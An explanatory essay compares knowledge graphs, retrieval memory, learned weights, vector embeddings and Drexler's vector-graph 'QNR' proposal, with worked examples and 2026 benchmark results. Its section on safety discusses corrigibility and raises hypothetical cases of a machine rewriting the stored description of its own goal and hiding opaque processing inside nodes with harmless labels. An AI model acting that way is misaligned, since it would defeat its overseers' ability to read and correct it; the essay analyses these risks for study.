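HippoRAG 2 used even more computation on LongBench-v2, a set of questions about very long documents, with mixed results. It raised the score on questions that span several documents from 35.1 to 40.3, but lowered it on questions about a single document from 37.5 to 33.8. Excluding the step of computing vectors, which takes little computation, it used about 187 million language-model tokens, about 300 times the 0.6 million that plain retrieval used. Someone who asks thousands of questions about the same documents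 could spread that computation across them, but it makes little sense for a few questions.

### Long conversations

A machine that works with the same people for years needs to remember what they said. A graph can serve as this memory, and the two alternatives are plain retrieval and putting the whole history in the prompt.

Zep's strongest result is on LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions, each about a history of roughly 115,000 tokens. Rasmussen and colleagues, who work for Zep, ran the test themselves.

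| | Correct | Response time | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 55.4% | 31.3 s | 115,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Zep | 63.8% | 3.2 s | 1,600 |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 60.2% | 28.9 s | 115,000 |
| GPT-4o with Zep | 71.2% | 2.6 s | 1,600 |

The company advertises a relative improvement of "up to 18.5%", which is a gain of 11 percentage points. The saving in prompt tokens is more impressive. Answering 100 questions takes 160,000 with Zep and 11.5 million without it, although these counts leave out building the graph, which requires several calls to a language model for each message. *Hierarchical Graph Memory for LLM Agents with Path-level Localization and Rewrite* (2026) also leaves construction out of its token counts, so it helps to check what such comparisons include.

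The gains were uneven. With GPT-4o, Zep raised the score on questions about users' preferences from 20.0% to 56.7%, but lowered the score on questions about what the assistant had said from 94.6% to 80.4%. The prompt with the whole history contained every word the assistant wrote. Zep also stores the original messages, but in this test it put only extracted facts and summaries in the prompt.

This test has a big gap because it doesn't include plain retrieval. Retrieving ten good passages would also have kept the prompt short and the answer fast. The results show that a selective memory can beat a very long prompt for these two models, but not that the memory has to be a graph.

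On LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations, Han and colleagues scored plain retrieval at 51.1 and HippoRAG 2 at 52.5. HippoRAG 2 used 17.4 million tokens in total, and plain retrieval used 4.9 million. In *E-mem* (2026), which promotes a competing method, plain retrieval scored 44.7, the original HippoRAG 46.9, and another graph memory, AriGraph, 45.8. Two separate groups found that a graph adds only about 1 or 2 points on this test.

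LoCoMo is also a weak test of long memory, since each conversation is only about 16,000 tokens, which current models can read at once. *REMem* (2026) reports a graph whose short descriptions of a LoCoMo conversation averaged about 21,700 tokens, more than the conversation itself.

Scores for putting the whole conversation in the prompt vary widely between papers. *E-mem* reports 48.9 for GPT-4o and 52.3 for GPT-5.1. *Mnemis* (2026) reports 72.3 and 80.6 for the two models it tested, and *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) reports 84.2. The papers use different models and instructions, and probably different scoring methods, so one paper's graph score can't be meaningfully compared with another's long-prompt score. Each paper also promotes its own memory system, so the system's designers had little reason to help the long prompt score well.

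### Whether stronger models shrink the gain

In the few direct comparisons, stronger models benefited more from the graph than weaker ones. On MultiHop-RAG, GraphRAG's local search added 2.0 points when Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights wrote the answers, and 5.4 points with the 70-billion version. When Han and colleagues also used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini to build the graph, the gain rose to 9.3 points. Zep's advantage over the long prompt grew from 8.4 points with GPT-4o-mini to 11.0 with GPT-4o. A better model extracts a better graph and probably makes better use of what it retrieves. But all of these models date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for today's best.

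Better vectors have had the opposite effect. In 2024 HippoRAG beat the plain retrieval methods of the time on two of its three question sets. A year later its designers found that the best plain retrieval, using newer and much larger vector models, beat every earlier graph method, including HippoRAG, on all three types of task they tested: simple look-ups, multi-hop questions and understanding long stories. Their new version, HippoRAG 2, regained the lead. They report an average gain of 7 points on multi-hop questions and little change elsewhere, but newer vectors could erase that lead too.

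Models that read long prompts well weaken the case for a graph even more when the history is short. In *Mnemis*, with the whole conversation in the prompt and no memory system, switching models raised the score on questions about time from 56.2 to 74.2. When a long prompt already scores 84 on LoCoMo, a perfect graph could add at most 16 points. Graphs remain most useful for histories and collections that are too long or too expensive to read for every question, where the main alternative is plain retrieval.

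Using graph retrieval and plain retrieval together seems to be the sensible choice. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of the questions were answered correctly only with GraphRAG's local search and 11.6% only with plain retrieval. Putting the results of both in the prompt improved on the better single method by 6.4% with the larger Llama model, but this requires running two searches.

Zep's dates may be more valuable than its links. A system that stores facts about people for years has to track which ones are out of date and where each one came from. But an ordinary table with dates and sources could record that too, without searching along links. Running Zep on LongMemEval-S with the links removed and the dates kept would show how much of its advantage comes from the graph.

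## The case for learned weights without an explicit graph

A language model paired with a knowledge graph still relies on its weights to interpret a question and work out the answer. Some researchers conclude that the weights should hold the knowledge too, without anyone choosing nodes and links. Their argument is partly historical, based on which methods have succeeded before, and partly technical, based on how a network represents a fact like "Austin is the capital of Texas" without being given a node for either place.

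### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years, AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs and made early gains, but general methods that used far more computation eventually did better. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, a program succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games it played against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

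Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. During a single research project, the available computing power looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems to be the only way to improve a program. Much more computing power soon becomes available, but a program full of special knowledge has trouble using it. He also thinks that the contents of minds, even simple-looking ideas such as space and objects, are too complicated for anyone to write down. He therefore argues that designers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things.

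Networks trained on ordinary text learned much of the common sense that Cyc's builders had entered by hand.

The lesson is harder to apply to graphs in general. Sutton's examples are games, which have a clear winner, and speech and images, for which there is plenty of data. It is also hard to separate a method from its contents. Sutton approves of convolution, which wires a network to treat a shape the same wherever it appears in a picture, but that wiring builds in human knowledge about pictures. Goertzel could say that an empty Atomspace is a method in the same sense, since a machine could fill it with its own concepts. That would be a good reply if Hyperon clearly improved with more computing power, but there is little evidence of that so far.

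### Concepts spread over many units

The older argument comes from connectionists, who model thought with networks of simple units. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland, David Rumelhart and others proposed that a network should represent a concept as a pattern over many units, with each unit helping to represent many concepts. A network with a separate unit for each concept would be closer to a graph with one node per concept.

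Here are three concepts over five units, where 1 means that a unit is active:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| California | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Austin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With one unit per concept, five units could represent five concepts. With patterns, there are 2⁵ = 32 possibilities.

The bigger advantage is that what the network learns about one thing carries over to similar things. Suppose it learns that Texas has a governor by adding 0.5 to the weight from each active unit to an output for "has a governor". Texas now gives that output a value of 1.5. California shares two active units with Texas, so it gives 1.0, even though the network wasn't trained on the fact that California has a governor. A graph needs a node for US state and two "is a" links to reach the same conclusion.

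Austin shares one unit with Texas, so the network outputs 0.5 for Austin having a governor. This is wrong because cities don't have governors, and correcting it takes further training. Adding a fact about Texas to a graph doesn't affect Austin in this way. The overlap between units therefore produces both the network's generalisations and some of its errors, and a graph avoids both until somebody adds the links.

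### Relations as steps between vectors

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, showed how vectors can hold relations as well as concepts. Their method, TransE, gives every entity a vector and every relation a vector, and trains them so that for each true triple:

head + relation ≈ tail

Here is the Dallas question in two dimensions, with Dallas at (1, 1), "located in" as (2, 1) and "capital" as (1, 3):

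- Dallas + located in = (1, 1) + (2, 1) = (3, 2), which is Texas
- Texas + capital = (3, 2) + (1, 3) = (4, 5), which is Austin

The same two steps work from other starting points. If Oakland is at (1, −3), they lead to California at (3, −2) and then to Sacramento at (4, 1). The program answers by adding numbers. It can also guess facts missing from the graph by finding the entity nearest to the resulting point.

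To find the vectors, the program starts with random numbers. It takes a true triple, such as (Texas, capital, Austin), and spoils it by replacing one end at random, which might give (Texas, capital, Houston). It then reduces this quantity:

loss = max(0, γ + d(true triple) − d(false triple))

Here d is the distance between head + relation and tail, and γ is how much smaller d should be for the true triple than for the false one. Suppose γ is 1, and d is 1.5 for the true triple and 1.2 for the false one. The loss is 1 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, so the program shifts the vectors a little. Once d is 0.2 for the true triple and 2 for the false one, the sum is −0.8. A negative sum counts as a loss of 0, so this pair no longer changes the vectors. The example ignores that the real method uses 20 or 50 dimensions and keeps every entity's vector at length 1.

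TransE has trouble when one head has many tails. Take the relation "contains city", which links Texas to Dallas, Austin and Houston, and put Houston at (4, 3). Texas plus "contains city" is a single point, and three different cities are supposed to be there. The best compromise is their average, (3, 3):

| | Position | Distance from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | (4, 3) | 1.00 |
| Austin | (4, 5) | 2.24 |
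| Dallas | (1, 1) | 2.83 |
| Texas | (3, 2) | 1.00 |

Texas is nearer to the point than Austin or Dallas, even though it is not one of its own cities. Training could fix this by moving all three cities to the same position, but then the program could no longer identify which one is the capital.

Bordes and colleagues measured the problem on 14,951 entities from Freebase, a large public graph. They hid one end of a triple and checked whether the right answer was among TransE's top ten predictions, after removing any other correct answers from the list. When predicting tails, TransE succeeded 19.7% of the time for relations with one head and many tails, compared with 66.7% for relations with many heads and one tail, such as "located in". Its wrong predictions are usually the right kind of thing. For the birthplace of the rapper Lil Wayne, its predictions included Atlanta, Austin and Dallas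 as well as New Orleans.

TransE learned from triples that people had already collected, so it doesn't show that a machine can learn without them. Language models learn from text, and they seem to develop a related structure. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) takes a model's internal vector for a subject, such as a person, and applies a fixed piece of arithmetic for each relation, such as birthplace, to predict the answer. Across three models, the top prediction was right 53% to 55% of the time on facts the models could already recall, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Simple arithmetic therefore recovers about half of these facts, and the models must store the rest in some less regular way.

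### "Texas" inside a language model

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised that "capital" and "Dallas" in one sentence go with "Austin".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, could not find the answer by examining single neurons, because most neurons have several unrelated functions. They instead trained a substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features", most of which are inactive at any one time and which often correspond to one recognisable concept. They then computed which active features influenced which others on this sentence, and drew a diagram that groups features with similar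 meanings. In the diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A path that bypasses the "Texas" features also contributes.

The diagram describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model produced something other than a capital.

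The replacement experiment is the most convincing. The team ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas sentence and activated the "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements with places that are not US states also worked, but the new features had to be activated more strongly.

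On this question, the network does what a program does with a graph, though no designer gave it a node for Texas or a link called "capital". It finds the state, then finds the capital of whichever state the first step supplied. The evidence is narrow, however. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. Whether such traces make a network as readable as a graph is a separate question.

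### Links in the prompt and maps in the weights

Researchers have more recently studied how networks store many relations at once. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about relations the prompts implied but didn't state. They spliced internal vectors from one prompt into another to find out what the vectors contained.

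In one experiment, the second prompt was "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". Qin and colleagues replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve". The models then named Alice as Eve's mother, whereas they would have named Daisy if Eve's vectors had contained the fact "has mother Daisy". They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, so Eve had taken over Beth's whole place in the family. The networks seem to keep the family's structure separate from the names and attach each name to a position in it. The attachment works by addition, much as in TransE. Adding the difference between two positions to one person's vector and subtracting it from the other's made the models behave as if the two people had swapped places.

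Another experiment tested whether the models work out distant relations while reading or only when answering a question. In "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", Carol is Alice's sister. Qin and colleagues moved the vectors for the second half of this sentence into the original prompt, where Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If those vectors had encoded Carol's place in the whole family, the models would have called her a sister. They mostly answered as if she were still a granddaughter, which means the vectors held the separate links and the models joined them when answering. In some cases, especially with families, the answers moved toward "sister", so this is the main method but not the only one.

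Weights can store facts in a form other than a list of separate links. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on graphs in which many separate paths lead out from a central node. The training covered every link between neighbouring nodes. Given the last node on a path, the network had to name the first one after the centre. If it had stored only the links, it would have to work back node by node, which should be extremely hard to learn because it received no feedback on the steps in between. Yet on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with paths of up to ten steps, the networks reached accuracies of up to 100% on paths they had not been trained to solve.

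The networks managed it because training had arranged the vectors into a map, with towns on the same road close together. A network can then find the first town in one step, by picking the neighbour of the city whose vector is most like that of the last town. The map appeared even when the networks had learned only which towns were neighbours, and when the researchers froze the vectors so that no map could form, the networks failed the route task. In tiny graphs, a plain table of links formed within two training steps while the map took about 100, so ease of learning can't explain why the map forms. Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't claim to know the full explanation.

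An explicit graph has no such map unless somebody computes one. However, the map gives only approximate answers and may suggest false links between things that merely lie close together. Each vector helps encode many facts, so changing one fact may disturb others. The tests used abstract symbols, and results on multi-step reasoning from memory in ordinary language have been mixed.

When neural networks have to reason about family relationships, they develop something like nodes and links. Defenders of graphs can fairly cite this as good evidence that the structure is useful, but it is also evidence that a designer doesn't have to provide it.

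### Systematic thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic objection to all this in 1988. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and human thought is full of such pairs. A system that builds thoughts out of parts has this ability automatically. Any program that can store (John, loves, Mary) can also store (Mary, loves, John), because the second has the same three parts in another order. A network might learn to handle both, but nothing in its design prevents it from learning one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that a network wired so that it had to learn both would just be a new way of building a symbolic machine.

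Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni replied with an experiment in 2023. They trained a standard network on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own word meanings. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "lug" a blue one and "dax fep" three red ones, then "lug fep" should mean three blue ones. After this training, the network handled new combinations about as accurately as people did and made similar mistakes. But the training had to be designed for this purpose, and the network still failed when it had to produce longer answers than it had practised.

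Ordinary language models now show some of the same ability without special training. When Qin and colleagues replaced the names in their prompts with random three-letter strings, models with more than about ten billion weights did as well as before. Qin and colleagues describe what they found inside the models as an approximate version of the symbolic machine that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026), however, calls such networks fragile when they have to follow chains of different relations. The studies it cites for this date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved greatly since.

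A narrower form of the objection still holds, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a guarantee and a network gives only a tendency that grows with size and training. One of Qin and colleagues' experiments shows how this tendency can fail. They changed only the internal entries that the model uses to retrieve Alice's name. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother. This contradiction can't arise in a graph that stores the relation as one link.

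### The reversal curse

The same weakness appears in ordinary training. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a language model that learns "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, and called this the reversal curse. One of their invented facts is that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey through Time". A model trained on sentences that begin with her name may complete them correctly and still fail to name the director when asked about the film. A graph stores the fact as a single triple, which a query can reach from either the director or the film.

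*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) relates the problem to the direction of training. A standard language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so the sentence about Barrington trains it to produce the film's title from her name but not the reverse.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares standard training with two methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them. The models saw most facts in both directions, so that they could learn that the relation was reversible, and some facts in only one. The table shows how often they could reverse the facts they had seen in only one direction.

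| | Standard training | Fill in hidden words | Standard training plus hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Reversal worked only if training sometimes hid the first name, so that the model had to restore it from the rest of the sentence. When the first name was never hidden, all the successful results fell to 0%. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, roughly as if the model had stored two unrelated facts. The methods make reversal work, but apparently by adding a second entry for each fact, while a graph needs only one.

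*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that changing the training data is also enough to overcome the reversal curse, even for a very small network. Noroozizadeh and colleagues avoided the problem on their large graphs by supplying every link in both directions.

As of 2026, the curse is avoidable in small models, but how much of it remains in the largest ones is less clear, since Coda-Forno and colleagues' biggest model had four billion weights. The curse also matters less in practice than it sounds, because it affects facts learned in training. A language model is much more flexible with facts in its prompt, so a search that adds the sentence about Barrington to the prompt largely solves the problem.

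### What these systems achieve in 2026

Sutton argues that general learning systems will outperform designed ones, and the results of 2026 support this. One of the most relevant tests is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. People can solve every game. Knowing many facts about the world helps little, so the test measures how well a system builds a model of an unfamiliar environment.

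ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other. The set-ups differed in what the model could remember between moves.

In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it used features OpenAI had designed for it, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories to make room. The table shows some of the results, grouped by how much reasoning the testers asked for.

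| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better at the lowest effort setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest without it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the same two features with tripling an earlier model's scores.

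Only the Standard scores allow a fair comparison between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol earned its score in the Standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7% in that set-up, which is still a very large gain. In the Provider Adapter set-up, Astra at maximum effort also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

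ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that researchers have no generally accepted test for general intelligence. Astra is extremely strong in some areas and unreliable in others. The paper lists other results OpenAI reports, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

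NARS, Cyc and OmegaClaw, which are built around an explicit graph, have so far produced no evidence comparable to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. NARS's results are on small simulated tasks.

Goertzel's side can rightly object that OpenAI has vastly more money and computing power than any graph project, so the results don't show what a graph could do with the same resources. Sutton would reply that investors put money into networks because the networks kept improving as they grew. Cyc never improved in that way, despite four decades of funding.

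### Notes, code and hybrids

A better reply is that Astra's success relied on symbols. While playing, it wrote itself compact notes in a notation it made up for each game. ARC Prize quotes one that reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". That is nearly a node with three links, for the player's position, load and direction. Other notes listed the controls and the order to use them in.

In a separate test, where Astra could run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. In a similar example from mathematics, according to AGI Society, OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify another model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open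 question about how fluids flow. On 10 September the proof was still awaiting independent scrutiny.

This is good evidence for hybrids in a broad sense. Exact symbols are useful for tracking positions, searching through routes and checking proofs, and even a very capable network works better when some things are written down. Sutton's argument allows for this, because he objects to building in what people have discovered, not to a machine inventing its own notation.

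Astra's results are much weaker evidence for giving the machine a graph that people have designed. Astra chose different symbols for different games, and nobody gave it a schema. It scored best when it also kept its hidden reasoning, which is not a graph that anybody can look up. One winning entry in ARC Prize's own competition, which used an open language model, provides similar evidence. ARC Prize (2026) notes that the entry's best run had all of the extra machinery turned off.

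A fairer test for the graph would compare one model's scores when it has the same amount of memory in two forms, free notes and an Atomspace. The test should also last much longer than a game, because no ARC-AGI-3 level requires a machine to keep millions of facts consistent for years, or to show somebody where each one came from.

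## The case for graphs made of vectors

GPT-6 Astra kept its game notes as text. Eric Drexler, while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a design in which a neural network learns to read and write a graph whose nodes are vectors instead of words. Nobody has to choose a schema or type in facts, but the knowledge is still stored outside the weights, in separate records he calls "quasilinguistic neural representations", or QNRs.

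### Vectors for words, links for grammar

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) replaces the words of a language with vectors and its grammar with a graph. A vector can stand for any word, and also for something that words describe badly, such as a particular face. The graph's links can represent the structure of any sentence, and also structures that no sentence has, such as a map of which proteins in a cell interact. These graphs, called QNRs, can therefore express everything a natural language can, and more.

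In symbols, a QNR has a set of nodes N, a set of links L, and two functions:

L ⊆ N × N, x : N → ℝᵈ, r : L → ℝᵏ

The function x gives each node a vector of d numbers, and the function r gives each link a vector of k numbers instead of a label such as "capital".

This defines only the format. Drexler set out the idea again in a 2022 post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*. A commenter there asked for a mathematical definition because they couldn't see how he had defined a grammar over vectors that really generalises logic and language. In Drexler's scheme, the network has to learn that grammar in training. His argument about expressiveness therefore shows that the format can express more than language can, but not that a network will learn to use that extra capacity well.

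Vectors also allow looser pattern matching. Suppose the vector for "capital" is (1, 0), "seat of government" is (0.96, 0.28) and "largest city" is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products gives a similarity to "capital" of 0.96 for "seat of government" and 0.8 for "largest city". A program that accepts anything above 0.9 can answer a question about the capital of Texas from a record about its seat of government, which exact matching would miss. If it accepts anything above 0.75, it will also use the record of the state's largest city and wrongly include "Houston" in its answer.

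### Learning to write the graph

Drexler suggests training two networks by translation. The first reads a text and writes a graph. The second sees only the graph and has to reproduce the text or translate it into another language. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the errors. This works because a vector can change by a tiny amount, so training can find which changes help. A word can't become slightly more like another word, which Drexler's full report, *QNRs* (2021), gives as one reason why natural language is a poor medium for neural networks to learn in. In another exercise, the network has to fill in a hidden part of a graph, much as language models learn to predict missing words.

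The graphs go into a large shared store that holds the details, while the weights hold skills and common sense. Drexler notes that a language model had memorised the first 824 digits of pi, and finds it implausible that adjusting a huge number of weights is the best way to store such details. A program searches the store by similarity, as in plain retrieval, and then follows the links. Several networks can add to the same store.

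The scale looked feasible even in 2021. The online marketplace Taobao was already searching about a billion items by similarity, using vectors of 160 numbers. Google's translation service processed more than 30 trillion words a year, about 100 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If converting text into a graph took no more computation than translating it, the same computing capacity could convert all of GPT-3's training text in under four days. But so far, building graphs from text has taken a lot of computation, as HippoRAG 2 showed.

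Similarity search could retrieve the vectors for Texas, capital and Austin without showing that they form one fact, so the store also needs explicit links. Drexler adds that when a program can compute a relation from the vectors themselves, as TransE does, explicit links only save time.

Drexler says there is no sharp line between QNRs and existing systems, and that QNRs are "arguably" already in use. HippoRAG 2 and Zep fit part of his description, because a language model writes the graph and a program searches it by similarity. But both store their facts in words and use vectors only as an index, so the facts would still be readable if every vector were deleted. In a QNR, the vectors are the facts. TransE learns its vectors, but from triples that people supplied. A 2022 system from DeepMind matched GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the weights by looking things up in an enormous store, which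 is good evidence for external memory, but the store held ordinary text.

### What Drexler expects for safety

Drexler thinks QNRs would make machines easier to understand. Because nodes combine much as words do, training should tend to give each one a distinct meaning. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could tell that part of a graph is about stars and not molecules, without understanding what it claims. In *QNR prospects* (2022), a review of his full report, the reviewer guesses that finding one belief in an ordinary network might get harder in proportion to the amount stored, while understanding one QNR concept might get harder only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Going from a million concepts to a billion would then make finding a belief 1,000 times harder and understanding a concept 1.5 times harder.

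Drexler also hopes that machines could learn what people value. A network could learn from laws, court records, history and fiction to predict how people react to what others do. An agent would consult this model before choosing an action. Drexler acknowledges that what people say can differ from what they would think after reflection. A better store of knowledge also doesn't ensure that an agent acts on what it knows people want.

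The third hope concerns corrigibility, which means that a machine doesn't resist people's attempts to correct it. If many agents rely on one shared store, people could correct them all by editing it, without retraining any. But Drexler notes in a footnote that an agent can rely on a store without constantly consulting it, because developers can train a network on the store's contents. Later edits to the store wouldn't change that network, just as later edits don't change rules that Soar has already compiled. The reviewer raises a harder case, in which the store contains the description of the machine's own goal and the machine becomes able to rewrite that description.

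Neither the prospectus nor the post reports an experiment. Drexler makes a sound argument that the format can express more than language, and he shows that many of the necessary parts already worked separately. His claims about safety are all forecasts, including the crucial assumption that training will produce nodes with clean, separate meanings.

### Where the opaque content goes

One commenter under *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* doubted that assumption, and called the problem "conservation of computation". A powerful learner left to itself will probably represent the world in complicated ways that people can't easily follow, because those ways are useful. If designers force it to use simple graphs of understandable pieces and it remains just as capable, the complicated processing is presumably still happening in the parts they didn't constrain. Trying to prevent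 this means working against the learning process, and gets harder as that process becomes more powerful.

Picking one word from a list of a million takes about 20 bits of information, while a QNR vector of 160 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 2,560 bits, or 128 times as much. So a node that people have labelled "Texas" could contain a great deal that the label doesn't cover. Drexler mentions that a system could save space by choosing each vector from a fixed list. With a list of a million vectors, each node would hold only about 20 bits. But that would give up much of the expressiveness that was the reason for using vectors, and the networks that read and write the graph would be just as opaque.

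Drexler replied that he didn't understand the phrase "conservation of computation", and that he rejects the idea of one agent that learns everything. He expects many specialised systems, each with enough capacity for its task but not vastly more. A system that drives a car doesn't need quantum physics in its weights if it can look the subject up. He accepts that skills such as driving and conversation may stay opaque.

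This answers part of the objection, since a small network has less room for hidden content. But it depends on designers limiting capacity, and in 2026 the leading companies sell very large models that each handle a huge range of tasks. The commenter seems right to conclude, more modestly, that such a graph could give people a rough picture of what a machine knows, but no detailed guarantees. Similarly, in a comment collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler expects that capable AI systems could explain each other's messages, whether in words or in vectors, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on that.

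Another commenter noticed that Drexler doesn't discuss drift. Retraining a network moves its vectors, so a new version may misread what an old one stored. If the old network used (4, 5) for Austin and the new one uses (4, 5) for Houston, every old record about Austin seems to be about Houston. Developers would have to freeze the vectors, which limits learning, or convert the whole store after each major change. The reviewer had hoped that Wikipedia's volunteers could add a standard vector to each article. But the reviewer found that adding concepts piecemeal would probably lower the quality, so the work needs more central management.

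### A whole triple in one vector

Drexler keeps the links, whereas an older technique packs entire triples into one vector using an operation called binding. In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) traces binding to Paul Smolensky's work in 1990. In a simple version, every concept and relation gets a random list of 1s and −1s. Real systems use thousands of entries, but eight are enough to follow the steps.

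| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1 |
| located in | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Texas | 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1 |
| capital | −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Austin | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Houston | −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1 |

**Binding** multiplies the three vectors of a triple, entry by entry:

- Dallas × located in × Texas = (1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1)
- Texas × capital × Austin = (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

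**Bundling** adds the results, so that one vector holds both facts:

- memory = (0, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2)

**Recovery** multiplies the memory by the known parts of a triple. Any entry times itself is 1, so the known parts cancel and leave the missing one, plus noise from the other triple. For the first step of the Dallas question:

- memory × Dallas × located in = (0, −2, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 2)

To identify this, the program compares it with each known vector by multiplying matching entries, adding them up and dividing by eight. Texas scores 1, Houston 0.5, Austin 0 and Dallas −0.5, so the answer is Texas. The second step uses that answer:

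- memory × Texas × capital = (0, −2, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, −2)

Austin now scores highest, with 1 against 0.5 for Houston, 0 for Texas and −0.5 for Dallas, so the program has answered a two-step question from a single list of eight numbers.

Multiplication ignores order, so this version gives "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" the same vector. The usual solution is to shuffle the entries of the last vector in a fixed way before multiplying, and to undo the shuffle after recovering that vector.

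Noise is a more serious limit. Suppose the vectors are random and have d entries, and the memory holds n triples. Each triple other than the right one adds a random amount to every score, with a typical size of 1/√d. Random amounts partly cancel, so together they grow with the square root of their number:

- right answer: 1 ± √((n − 1)/d)
- wrong answer: 0 ± √(n/d)

With 10,000 entries and 100 triples, the typical error is 0.1, and the right answer stands out. With 1,000 triples, the typical error is 0.32. If the program then compares the result with a million concepts, about 800 wrong ones will score above 1. Keeping the same accuracy with twice as many triples requires a vector twice as long.

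Bundling lets a neural network take in a whole set of facts as one vector of fixed size, but it doesn't save space. A list of 100 triples needs about 6,000 bits if each part of a triple takes 20 bits, while a vector with 10,000 one-byte entries needs 80,000. Trained vectors also make the noise worse than random ones do. Drexler wants similar concepts to have similar vectors, but the more Austin's vector resembles Houston's, the easier it is to recover the wrong city.

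### Overmann's associative memory

Peter Overmann's proposal for general machine intelligence avoids this noise by binding concepts differently. Nearly every entry in his vectors is 0, so each concept is in effect a small set of positions, perhaps 10 chosen at random out of 2,000. To bind "red" and "circle", his program generates a new random set for "red circle" and stores all three sets together in a memory that completes partial patterns. It does the same for "blue square". Merging the two new sets gives a bundle of "red circle" and "blue square". When the program adds "red" to the bundle, the memory matches two of the three parts of the first pattern and returns the third, "circle".

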